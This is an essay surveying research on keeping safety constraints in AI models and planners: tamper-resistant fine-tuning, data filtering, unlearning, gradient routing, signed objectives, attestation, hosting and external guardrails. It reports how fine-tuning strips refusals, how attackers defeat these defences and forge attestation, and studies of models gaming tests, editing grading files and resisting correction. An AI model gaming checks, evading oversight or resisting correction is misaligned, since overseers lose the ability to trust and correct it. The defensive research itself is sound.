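A multiplier that is too small can be worse than none, because enlarged weights also produce larger gradients, which speed up training if it doesn't diverge. Rosati and colleagues found this when they tried to remove refusal from GPT-OSS-20B. Without SpecDef, the gentlest training took 580 steps to make over 60 percent of the model's answers harmful. With a multiplier of 1,000, the runs ended after an average of 16 steps, with about two-thirds of answers rated harmful. Only some of those runs broke the model, whereas all the runs with a multiplier of 10,000 did. A developer would have to test each model to find a safe multiplier.

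Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef against three more sophisticated training methods, which might defeat it because they can adjust their steps to the curvature. The most successful method still recovered the knowledge in some runs when the multiplier was 1,000, but it broke the model in every run at 100,000.

### The limit on this kind of defence

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows what the developer did can restore fast training by making the model larger. They concede that SpecDef isn't secure against such an attacker, and they didn't try to disguise the change.

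One of the proof's two parts concerns where a defender can raise the curvature. If the inputs have a limited size and the fixed operations between layers don't amplify them much, as in most modern networks, then only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. A defence that relies on raising the curvature therefore has to enlarge some of their singular values.

The other part concerns how much larger an attacker must make the model to reverse the change. If the largest singular value is $M$, an attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by making the model about $k$ times larger, without changing its outputs. A singular value of a million falls to 1,000 in a model twice the size and to 100 in one three times the size. The defender's multiplier has to grow exponentially with $k$, while the attacker's model grows in proportion to it. Squaring $M$ only doubles the $k$ that the attacker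 needs.

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to all the layers of a model with 360 million parameters, then measured how much larger the model had to be to restore fast training. It had to be about four times as large with a multiplier of 100,000, about six times with a million, and about ten times with 10 million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time for each training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which many home computers could handle. A tenfold increase in size would be a much greater obstacle for a model with a trillion parameters.

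The attacker only has to deal with the layers that the developer changed. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model with one protected layer, a small addition to the model defeated a multiplier of a billion. Protecting only a few layers keeps the model small for its users but also makes the protection easy to remove.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the work an attacker needs to do. Rosati and colleagues think an attack that takes less work is unlikely, but they don't prove that none exists. They also sometimes write as if their conclusion covered every defence that works by slowing training, which is more than they prove. They found that models protected by TAR, RepNoise and several other defences had singular values much like those of an ordinary model, so these methods must slow training in some other way. These defences probably make the loss unusually flat around the harmful data.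 The theorem doesn't rule out defences of that kind, but in the experiments they were easier to defeat than SpecDef.

### Preventing accidents without preventing fine-tuning

SpecDef is better suited to preventing accidents than to stopping attackers. A careless operator who fine-tunes a protected model in the usual way will probably break it within a few steps. The operator can't miss that, whereas fine-tuning an unprotected model can remove refusal while the model appears to work normally. The method mainly deters attackers with little skill or money, and Rosati and colleagues don't expect it to stop a government that is developing weapons. SpecDef also leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so any prompt that got past its refusals before will still do so.

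SpecDef's major drawback as a way to prevent accidents is that it obstructs harmless fine-tuning as much as harmful fine-tuning. A developer could accept this for a model that people are meant to run but not adapt. For most open-weight models, it would remove one of the main reasons to download them. If somebody reversed the protection and published the unprotected model, careless operators could also use that copy instead.

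Zheng and colleagues had already tried to slow only the harmful task. Their method raises the condition number, which is the highest curvature divided by the lowest, for harmful data and keeps it low for other data. In the two-layer example, the condition number rises from 4 to 40,000 for a task that depends on both directions, but a task that depends only on the first direction is unaffected. If the data for both tasks vary most and least in the same directions, no choice of weights can slow one task and spare the other. Zheng and colleagues tested the method on simple linear models and image classifiers. Tasks may be harder to separate in language models, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning and mathematics training change many of the same directions in the weights.

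Nguyen and colleagues extended the idea to language models with a method called BECON. As well as raising the condition number for harmful data, it trains the model so that the gradient on that data is small. If an attacker's step moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ directly downhill, the harmful loss $L_H$ falls by about

$$\rho\,\lVert \nabla L_H(\theta) \rVert$$

so a small gradient means that each step achieves little. This part of the method did most of the work. In one test, a customer fine-tuned a model on data that was 20 percent harmful, and the share of harmful answers afterwards was 23.9 percent with ordinary safety training. Raising the condition number alone reduced it to 20.1 percent, reducing the gradient alone brought it to 10.4 percent, and the two together brought it to 3.7 percent.

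Attackers who have the weights can train longer. The table shows the percentage of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers that were harmful after different numbers of passes through a training set containing only harmful examples.

| Defence | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
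| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

BECON protected best against short attacks and RepNoise against attacks of 20 and 50 passes, but after 100 passes all three had failed to about the same extent. Nguyen and colleagues therefore say their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

Unlike SpecDef, BECON left the model able to learn harmless tasks. After fine-tuning, the protected model classified 88.5 percent of news articles correctly, compared with 84.1 percent for the unprotected model, and judged the tone of film reviews about as accurately. It did slightly worse at school mathematics, scoring 16.0 percent compared with 18.2 percent. The protection also reduced general ability somewhat, lowering the score on a set of science questions from 76.3 to 71.7 percent before any fine-tuning.

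## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

TAR, SpecDef and similar defences are designed to make constraints hard to remove, but none has withstood every attack. A developer can instead try to limit the model's dangerous abilities, on the assumption that someone will remove the constraints. A model that never learned a subject may comply with requests for help with it, but its answers will be useless. To get useful answers, the attacker must also find suitable material and train the model on it.

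### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data with very little text about dual-use biology, meaning research that could help someone make a weapon as well as a medicine.

Their filter has up to two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a blocklist and keeps any document with fewer than two, which is over 90 percent of them. The second is a small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, that checks the documents the first stage flagged and restores those that share only the vocabulary of dangerous material. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training. For most of the training data, the researchers used only the blocklist, which removed about 8 percent of documents. For the last phase of training, they made a strict version of the data using only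 the blocklist, which removed about 9 percent of documents, and a milder version using both stages, which removed about 5 percent.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering had no visible effect on scores on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

Measuring what the models didn't know was harder. The standard test consists of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to biological weapons, and a model can score 46 percent by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on it.

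The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. How long a filtered model resists probably depends on how the attacker trains it. The one that Rosati and colleagues tested lasted only 126 steps, although the two teams may have used different scores to define recovery.

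Filtering gives better protection against careless operators. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. Operators can accidentally weaken a model's refusals through such fine-tuning, but they are unlikely to teach it virology that way.

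Filtering is weakest when the prompt contains the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When given the abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right text can also read it without the model's help. For a hosted model, the weakness could be useful, because the developer could give trusted customers a database of the missing material.

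They also tried adding false information about the subject to the last phase of training. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. They suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess.

### What relearning costs

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of an attack using 10,000 training steps at about $50. They treat that much training as enough to reverse the safeguard, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that their models withstood it. An attacker who can pay for 10,000 steps can probably pay for many more.

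O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the greater obstacle. The harmless datasets and tests that they and other researchers use cost over $200,000 to make, and hazardous data would be harder to assemble.

Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments indicate that relearning is cheap when the attacker already has the data. They trained protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as chatbots learn from text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the larger models worse at predicting viral sequences and the effects of mutations in them, with almost no effect on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, at a cost of at most about $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The computation needed rose steeply with size, and a model 20 times as large needed at least 30 times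 as much to recover.

Filtering also has a greater effect on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When whole medical documents were removed, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When individual medical tokens were removed instead, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth. A model can learn from a medical sentence in an otherwise unrelated document, and a document-level filter can remove that sentence only by discarding the whole document.

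The filtered models could still learn to refuse. After refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did. It could recognise these questions with little knowledge of medicine because it only had to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar material. Filtering by document worked less well, and the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

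Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add unlearning to filtering in *DETER*. Once every 50 training steps, they take a step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. They then count how many tokens of medical text an attacker must train the model on before it predicts such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives this number in millions. The unlearned models were also trained on filtered data.

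| Parameters | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Unlearning | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The relative gain is large and grows with model size, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the tokens used in the largest model's original training. These numbers are also far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps partly because the two papers measure different things. A model can become good at predicting the style and vocabulary of medical articles long before it can answer difficult questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well past the point of recovery, the suppressed model remained worse at medical questions than the model trained on filtered documents, but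 matched the one trained on filtered tokens.

### Why unlearning wears off

A developer who filters the training data has to label the whole dataset and decide what to leave out before an expensive training run. Unlearning is applied to a finished model and needs only a few labelled examples, but further training often brings the knowledge back quickly.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on both languages. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it.

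They also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the same oracle, and this model learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The two imitators had the same teacher and behaved nearly the same, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must come from what was already in their weights. Unlearning can keep knowledge from showing up in any test of a model's answers while leaving much of the underlying structure in its weights.

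Training a new model to imitate an existing one is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues propose unlearning first, then distilling. The new model learns from the unlearned model's outputs, which no longer contain the unwanted knowledge, and does not inherit its weights, which still do. In tests on removing Korean and on removing multiplication and division, the distilled models resisted relearning much better than models that had only undergone unlearning, and some came close to a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

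Distilling into an entirely new model takes a lot of computation. A cheaper version damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the size normally used to start a new model, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight keeps 40 percent of its value and gains noise at 6 percent of the usual strength. A higher $\alpha$ slows relearning but means the repair takes more computation. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did, used 60 to 80 percent of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

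The repair has to be thorough. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, they repaired it with a tiny fraction of the text Google had used to train it, and the model's general-knowledge score ended up almost 5 percent lower. The results also depend on the teacher, which is the model that has already been through unlearning. In the arithmetic experiments, distillation helped less when the unlearning method had damaged the teacher's ability to add and subtract but left some of its ability to multiply and divide.

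### Training knowledge into a removable part

Gradient routing takes a different approach. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the model learn the dangerous subject but control where in the network it does so, then delete that part. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, give a simple version. They reserve a small share of each layer for the dangerous subject and follow three rules during training:

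1. On text labelled as dangerous, the whole network makes the prediction, but training updates only the reserved weights.
2. On text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
3. On unlabelled text, training updates everything.

Before release, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

Filtering out the dangerous text would be enough if the labels were perfect, but routing is more useful when they miss some of it. A filter leaves the missed text in the data, and the model learns from it. With routing, the reserved part has already learned to predict this kind of text, so most of what the model learns from the missed examples also ends up there, and the developer deletes it with the rest. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a chosen position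 in the network's activations, and that position also came to represent Oregon, Sacramento and other related places.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the dangerous subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. The leak was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

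They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then counted how many tokens of biology text it took to restore the knowledge. A model that had undergone ordinary unlearning needed 13 million tokens, and the routed model needed 92 million. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well needed 92 million. Routing therefore resisted relearning as well as strict filtering did, and it preserved more of what the model had learned from neighbouring subjects. However, it slowed learning in general by the equivalent of 5 or 6 percent of the computation.

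An early test on dangerous knowledge had more mixed results. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the reserved part made the model much worse at virology, but also at ordinary text, and they had to repair it with a little more training. After they retrained it on two virology documents, its error was 0.18 above the original level on virology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text, which is a real but fairly small removal.

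Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language a removable module each, so one training run can produce models with different combinations of abilities. Filtering would need a separate run for each combination. With complete labels, removing a module worked about as well as filtering. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, routing worked clearly better. On the removed subjects, the routed model performed as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, and the filtered model performed as well as one 85 percent of the way through, so even routing left a good deal of knowledge in place.

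Gradient routing puts the dangerous ability in a separable part of the model, which the developer removes before anyone else has the weights. Separability therefore helps the defender, whereas in LeCun's planner or a language model with a detachable safety adapter, it makes the constraint easy to remove. The developer can keep the complete model on its own servers for customers it trusts. It must guard the missing part, because switching a module back on in Roland and colleagues' models restores the ability in full. Someone who stole the module could attach it to the public model without any training.

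### Knowledge, conduct and goals

All of these methods suit knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Earlier researchers who filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. A model can produce an insult without having seen many examples, because insults require no rare facts, and it may need some examples to learn what to avoid.

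Routing may do more than filtering to shape how a model behaves. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied it to cheating, where a model earns a reward by gaming the test instead of solving the problem. Their automatic monitor could recognise only one way of cheating. When they penalised what it caught, the model switched to another method and cheated in about 26 percent of attempts. When they routed what the model learned from the flagged attempts to a removable part and deleted that part, cheating fell almost to zero. This helps developers make a model behave well, but an attacker could probably teach it to cheat again with much less material than it takes to teach virology.

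Computer security is a harder case because the dangerous ability is largely the same as the useful one. Finding a flaw in a program and repairing it both require understanding the program. A developer could remove articles about attacks, but a model that is good at programming might work out much of their content. Roland and colleagues isolated a cybersecurity module, but they tested how well the model predicted research papers on the subject, not whether it could break into a computer. They accept that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a desired one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. Biology has a milder form of the problem. Suppressing medicine in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model also made it somewhat worse at biology questions, though the loss was about a seventh as large as in medicine.

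Removing knowledge also doesn't control which goal a capable planner is given. An agent that can plan a delivery route can plan the same route for a thief, and there is no particular set of facts that only the thief needs. For some planners, such as the drug-discovery program with its toxicity penalty, removing dangerous knowledge would even disable the safety constraint, because a planner must be able to predict a danger to avoid it. A language model, by contrast, can refuse to discuss a subject it knows nothing about.

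## Protecting a separate objective component

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a planner doesn't restrict which goals people can give it, so a developer who wants to keep a constraint in place also has to protect the objective component. They could limit who can change it, keep it on their own servers, make the planner depend on it, or add a check outside the agent. Researchers have tested some of these protections on language models, cloud computers and agents in very simple simulated worlds. For a planner like LeCun's, the case for them is still mostly theoretical.

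### Permissions and signatures

File permissions are the simplest protection. If only an administrator can write to the file that holds the objective, an operator with an ordinary account can't lower a penalty by mistake. But whoever owns the computer is its administrator and can change the permissions.

A digital signature lets a system reject an objective that its owner hasn't approved, even if someone has replaced the file. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, describe such a scheme for rules that check an AI system's commands, with self-driving cars as their example. An objective component could use the same scheme. The owner has a private key for making signatures, which never leaves a chip on a USB device. The system has the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. An update takes five steps:

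1. The owner plugs the USB device into an offline computer that holds the new rules.
2. The computer calculates a hash of the rules, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
3. The chip uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature.
4. Someone copies the rules and the signature to the system. The channel doesn't have to be secure, because the next step would expose any tampering.
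5. The system calculates the hash of the rules it received and uses the public key to check the signature against it. It loads the rules only if they match.

Wang and colleagues calculate that guessing a 256-bit key would take about $6 \times 10^{47}$ years, even if each of the world's 8 billion people contributed a 128-core processor. But an attacker who holds the whole system doesn't need the key, because they can delete the signature check or replace the public key with their own. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this with a security chip that verifies each piece of software as the machine starts. The chip protects only that machine, so someone with a copy of the weights can run the planner on another one.

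The owner also has to decide what to sign. In the route example, an operator made the planner choose a route through the hazard by tripling the weight on travel, without changing the hazard penalty. A signature on the penalty alone would not detect that change. The owner could sign the whole objective, but then every new goal would need a signature, and a separate objective would lose much of its convenience. A better option may be to leave the goal unsigned and sign a rule that excludes hazardous routes before the planner scores them.

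*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of signatures by requiring them only for changes that loosen the constraints. Its system keeps a list of the effects that an agent's actions may have, such as reading files or repairing code. Anyone, including the agent, can remove an effect from the list, but adding one requires the operator's signature, even if the same update removes others.

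This works because each permission is either granted or not. With penalties, it is harder to tell which changes are stricter. If one route crosses a fire and the other crosses a flood, raising the penalty for fire may send the planner through the flood.

Signatures are most useful against a careless operator, because the system won't load an altered objective and the operator will notice immediately. Customers of a hosted system can't reach the objective file, so there a signature mainly guards against mistakes by the host's staff. Someone who holds the weights can remove the signature check.

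### Attestation and its failures

A developer could make the check harder to remove by encrypting the planner's weights and sending the decryption key only to computers that will run the planner with an approved objective. To do this, the developer has to find out what a distant computer is running. Remote attestation provides evidence of this. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's other software can't read or alter, including its operating system. Based on the accounts in *TEE Anchor* (2026) and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), attestation for a planner would work as follows:

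1. The chip maker builds a secret into each processor, and the processor derives from it a key for signing reports.
2. When the protected area starts, the processor calculates a hash of the code and data loaded there, including the objective.
3. The processor puts the hash in a report and signs it.
4. The developer checks that the signature traces back to a genuine chip, and compares the hash with those of the approved versions.
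5. If both checks succeed, the developer sends the decryption key to the protected area.

NVIDIA's graphics processors, which run many AI models, already work in a similar way. They release the keys for a protected session only after attestation succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

The report describes the software at launch, but it is no evidence that the approved objective is a good one. In LeCun's agent, it also wouldn't cover the weights that the configurator sets later, so an approved agent could still reduce a safety term's weight to zero while it runs. Someone might also change the model file between the check and its use. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes closing this gap by checking the model and running it on the same graphics processor.

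Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer from working with a spy agency to produce valid reports for a fake protected area. Flaws in the chips can also make forgery possible. The same survey describes one, ÆPIC Leak, that allowed attackers to extract secrets and forge reports without physical access.

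Physical access is a more serious problem here, because the person the developer wants to restrict may own the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted signing keys from a fully updated Intel server by intercepting the traffic between its processor and memory. Their equipment cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such attacks. With the stolen keys they could forge reports for any software. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attack takes only three minutes but also requires control of the core of the operating system, which a machine's owner already has.

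Intel and AMD consider physical attacks beyond the scope of their products' protections, and Intel has indicated that it can't fix the weakness in existing processors with an update. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors from an approved list. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes having organisations endorse particular machines.

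Attestation may therefore work for a planner that a developer licenses to companies using a trusted data centre. It would also stop a careless operator there from running an unapproved objective. It can't protect an open-weight planner, because anyone can run the unencrypted weights on a computer that doesn't have to produce an attestation report. These methods come from cloud computing, and the experiments didn't involve planners with a separate objective.

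### Keeping the agent on the developer's servers

A developer who hosts the whole agent doesn't have to trust anyone else's hardware, because customers send goals and receive plans but never get copies of the objective, the planner or the weights. The API that Ekins proposed for drug-discovery software would work this way.

Hosting only the objective gives much less protection, because someone who holds the rest of the agent can connect a new objective. How much work this takes depends on the objective. The planner that Terver and colleagues built needs only an image of the goal, while GPT-2's reward model took up to 60,000 human ratings.

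A remote objective would also slow the planner down. LeCun's actor needs a new score each time it revises a plan. If each request to the server takes 50 milliseconds, a decision with 100 revisions takes five seconds, which is too slow for a car. If a developer can host only one part, the predictor is usually a better choice because it would be the most expensive part for an attacker to rebuild.

A separate objective makes it easier for a host to screen its customers' changes. The host can read the proposed objective weights, run the planner with them on test cases and reject them if the planner crosses a hazard. Screening is harder when a customer fine-tunes the agent's perception or world model, because the training data might teach the agent to overlook a hazard even if none of it refers to the constraint.

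The evidence on screening training data comes from language models. The 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model comply with harmful requests. A host therefore also needs to test the agent after fine-tuning, as Microsoft does with language models.

Hosting is probably the strongest protection against both careless operators and hosted customers. The host can keep the constraint outside the part that customers change, test the result and restore an earlier version. Hosting also keeps the weights private, but it offers no protection against anyone who obtains them through theft or a public release.

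### Making the planner depend on the constraint

If other people will have the weights, the developer could try to make the constraint harder to remove by repeating it in several parts of the agent. LeCun's 2024 slides already include separate guardrails at each level of planning. The critic can also learn to predict the penalty for violating the constraint, and the module that proposes actions can learn not to suggest forbidden ones.

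Repeating a safety constraint at every level of planning makes it only slightly harder to remove. One edit removes the constraint everywhere if all levels read the same hazard weight. If each level has its own weight, the attacker has to make one edit per level, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of levels.

Learned copies cost more to remove because the attacker has to retrain them. Suppose there are $k$ separate settings, each costing $e$ to edit, and that retraining the critic and the proposal module costs $R_c$ and $R_p$. Removing every copy then costs

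$$C_{\text{copies}} = k e + R_c + R_p$$

Suppose also that the critic took 6 percent of the original training compute, the proposal module took 4 percent, and perception and the world model took the rest. Removing the constraint would then take at most about 10 percent of the compute used to build the agent, compared with almost none when the constraint was a single number. It would probably take far less, because an attacker can start from the existing modules and get all the training examples from the world model and the edited objective.

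An attacker might also let the planner search without the proposal module. If the module normally narrows 1,000 possible actions to 10, the planner would have to score 100 times as many. It could still find the same plans, but the extra search time could make the agent less capable when it needs to act quickly.

There is a further limit on what repetition can achieve. All the copies learn about hazards from the same perception module, so an attacker who makes that module overlook a hazard disables every copy at once. If this costs $P$, the removal cost is no more than

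$$C \le \min(C_{\text{copies}},\, P)$$

Once $C_{\text{copies}}$ exceeds $P$, adding more copies has no effect. Mini and colleagues did something similar to this kind of attack when they hid the cheese from their maze network.

A more ambitious developer could train the whole agent so that its abilities depend on the constraint. An attacker might then have to retrain the world model too, and removing the constraint could take almost as much work as building the agent. The developer can't do this just by training the world model only on safe situations, because a planner has to predict a hazard to avoid it. SEAM trains a language model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its other abilities. This is closer to what the developer would need, but SEAM's inventors haven't tested it on planners.

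Fine-tuning can remove a language model's refusal behavior and leave most of its abilities intact, so storing a constraint and an ability in the same weights doesn't make the ability depend on the constraint. Freezing the weights most responsible for refusal gave little protection against this.

Repetition mostly delays the damage a careless operator causes, because a critic that keeps learning will eventually adopt the altered objective. A customer using a hosted system could cause the same gradual loss if the host lets them change penalties while the critic keeps learning. Repetition does make removing the constraints harder for someone who holds the weights, but nobody has measured how much harder.

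### A check outside the agent

A check with its own sensors could still detect a hazard that the agent overlooks. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a check for robots that use large pre-trained models to see, plan or move. One layer monitors the robot for risks, sometimes with extra sensors. Another layer has a decision gate, which blocks unsuitable plans and triggers replanning, and an action gate, which adjusts or stops commands before they reach the motors.

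They give the example of a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule might make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand. In their design, the monitor gives the action gate a moving zone around the child. The gate keeps the robot 1 metre away, although 0.3 metres would be enough to avoid a collision. The robot slows down and puts the pan down farther away.

With a gate of this kind, editing the agent's objective no longer removes the constraint. In the route example, someone could set the hazard weight to zero or −10, and the planner would choose the route through the hazard, but the gate would still reject it. This works only if the gate is independent. Kim and colleagues want it to share no parameters or training objectives with the models it monitors. They acknowledge that this is difficult if the gate uses a large pre-trained model, because such models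 often learn from the same data and may make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues argue for the proposed architecture with examples like the hot pan, and Qin and colleagues provide some experimental evidence from software agents. They asked two language models with about 7 billion parameters to repair faulty programs, and repeatedly told them that their work was still failing. Without a gate, the models tried to edit the files used to grade them in 27 and 31 percent of runs, and in every run on their hardest tasks. These edits were forbidden, though the models didn't succeed in cheating. With a gate that judged each action by its effect, none of the forbidden edits went through.

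Qin and colleagues also attacked the gate with 32 disguised actions. A simple blocklist allowed 75 percent of them, while a monitor that traced what each action did as it ran allowed none. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because an attacker would look for a disguise the researchers hadn't thought of. They don't claim that their gate can judge every possible action, and they note that the general problem has no complete solution.

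They also prove a useful limit on what an agent can do by learning. Over a run of any length, the probability that it exceeds its permissions is at most

$$\delta_{\text{check}} + \delta_{\text{bypass}} + \delta_{\text{forgery}}$$

These terms are the probabilities that the gate misjudges an action, that something bypasses the gate, and that someone forges the record of what the operator approved. The limit doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so bad training can make the agent useless but can't give it new permissions. The proof assumes that the learned parts of the agent can't write to the gate or its rules. That is reasonable for an agent in a well-built system, but a person who owns the computer could change both the gate and its rules.

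Kim and colleagues call their guardrail "non-bypassable" because every command passes through it on the way to the motors, but that holds only while the wiring stays the same. Wang and colleagues state this limit more explicitly by excluding physical attacks. In their car, the AI runs on a separate device and only the rule module can send commands to the steering and brakes. A robot's owner could rewire it, or install the agent in another robot that has no guardrail.

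An outside check can stop a careless operator or a customer using a hosted model if someone else maintains the check. It can stop a person who holds the weights only if another party controls something that person needs. For example, a bank can refuse a payment, and a laboratory can refuse to make a toxic molecule, whichever program planned it. Such checks can prevent harm even after the agent's safety constraint has been removed.

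### Correcting a protected goal

The main objection to all these protections is that whatever stops an attacker from changing a system's goal may also stop the owner from correcting it. This is serious because owners will make mistakes. In Byrnes's example, a measure of human happiness rewards drugging people.

This conflict is worst for repetition and joint training. If an attacker has to retrain a tenth of the agent to remove a constraint, the owner may have to retrain about as much to correct it. The owner may have better data and more computers, but has no shortcut that the attacker lacks. Krishna and colleagues put safety in a separate adapter partly to avoid this problem in language models, but this also makes the adapter very easy to remove.

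Signatures avoid much of the conflict because the owner can make changes easily with a key that an attacker doesn't have. The remaining danger is that the owner loses the key or someone steals it. Wang and colleagues suggest sharing the authority among several people and requiring a certain number of them to sign. Suppose each person's key has a 5 percent chance of being lost and a 5 percent chance of being stolen, independently of the others.

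| Signatures required | Chance that the owner can't sign | Chance that a thief can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three signatures out of five makes theft much less likely to succeed than a single key does, and makes the owner much less likely to be unable to correct a mistake. Requiring all five protects better against theft, but makes it quite likely that the owner will be unable to correct a mistake. Qin and colleagues require a signature only to loosen a constraint. This allows an owner to respond quickly to a danger, but it would also let an attacker disable an agent by removing its permissions.

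Hosting makes correction easiest, since the developer can change the only copy that matters. Outside checks can also be easy to correct. Wang and colleagues store their rules as data so that a transport authority could update them without rewriting the software. Kim and colleagues want to be able to replace each part of their guardrail without retraining the rest.

The agent itself may resist correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews research on agents that have an incentive to interfere with the process that evaluates them, including the people who enforce their goals. One remedy is to have an agent judge possible futures by its current goal, so that it gains nothing by switching to an easier goal. But such an agent also has a reason to avoid correction, because it would be less likely to achieve its current goal afterwards.

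In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) proposes a way to construct a goal that makes an agent accept corrections. In one example, an agent must cross a square that may trigger a shutdown request to reach its target. A button elsewhere disables these requests. An agent that cares only about the target will ignore the request. If the designer forbids ignoring it, the agent will take a detour to press the button. If the designer rewards the agent for shutting down, it will try to trigger the request.

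Hudson gives the agent a free option to refuse any update, and then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, whether or not it did. A small bonus $\delta$ for accepting settles the choice:

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}(i = 1)$$

Here $Q_G(s,a_0)$ measures how well action $a$ would serve the original goal $G$ if the agent refused updates. The last term adds $\delta$ if the agent accepts updates ($i = 1$) and nothing if it refuses ($i = 0$). The agent chooses each action for its immediate reward alone, so it has no reason to protect its future goals.

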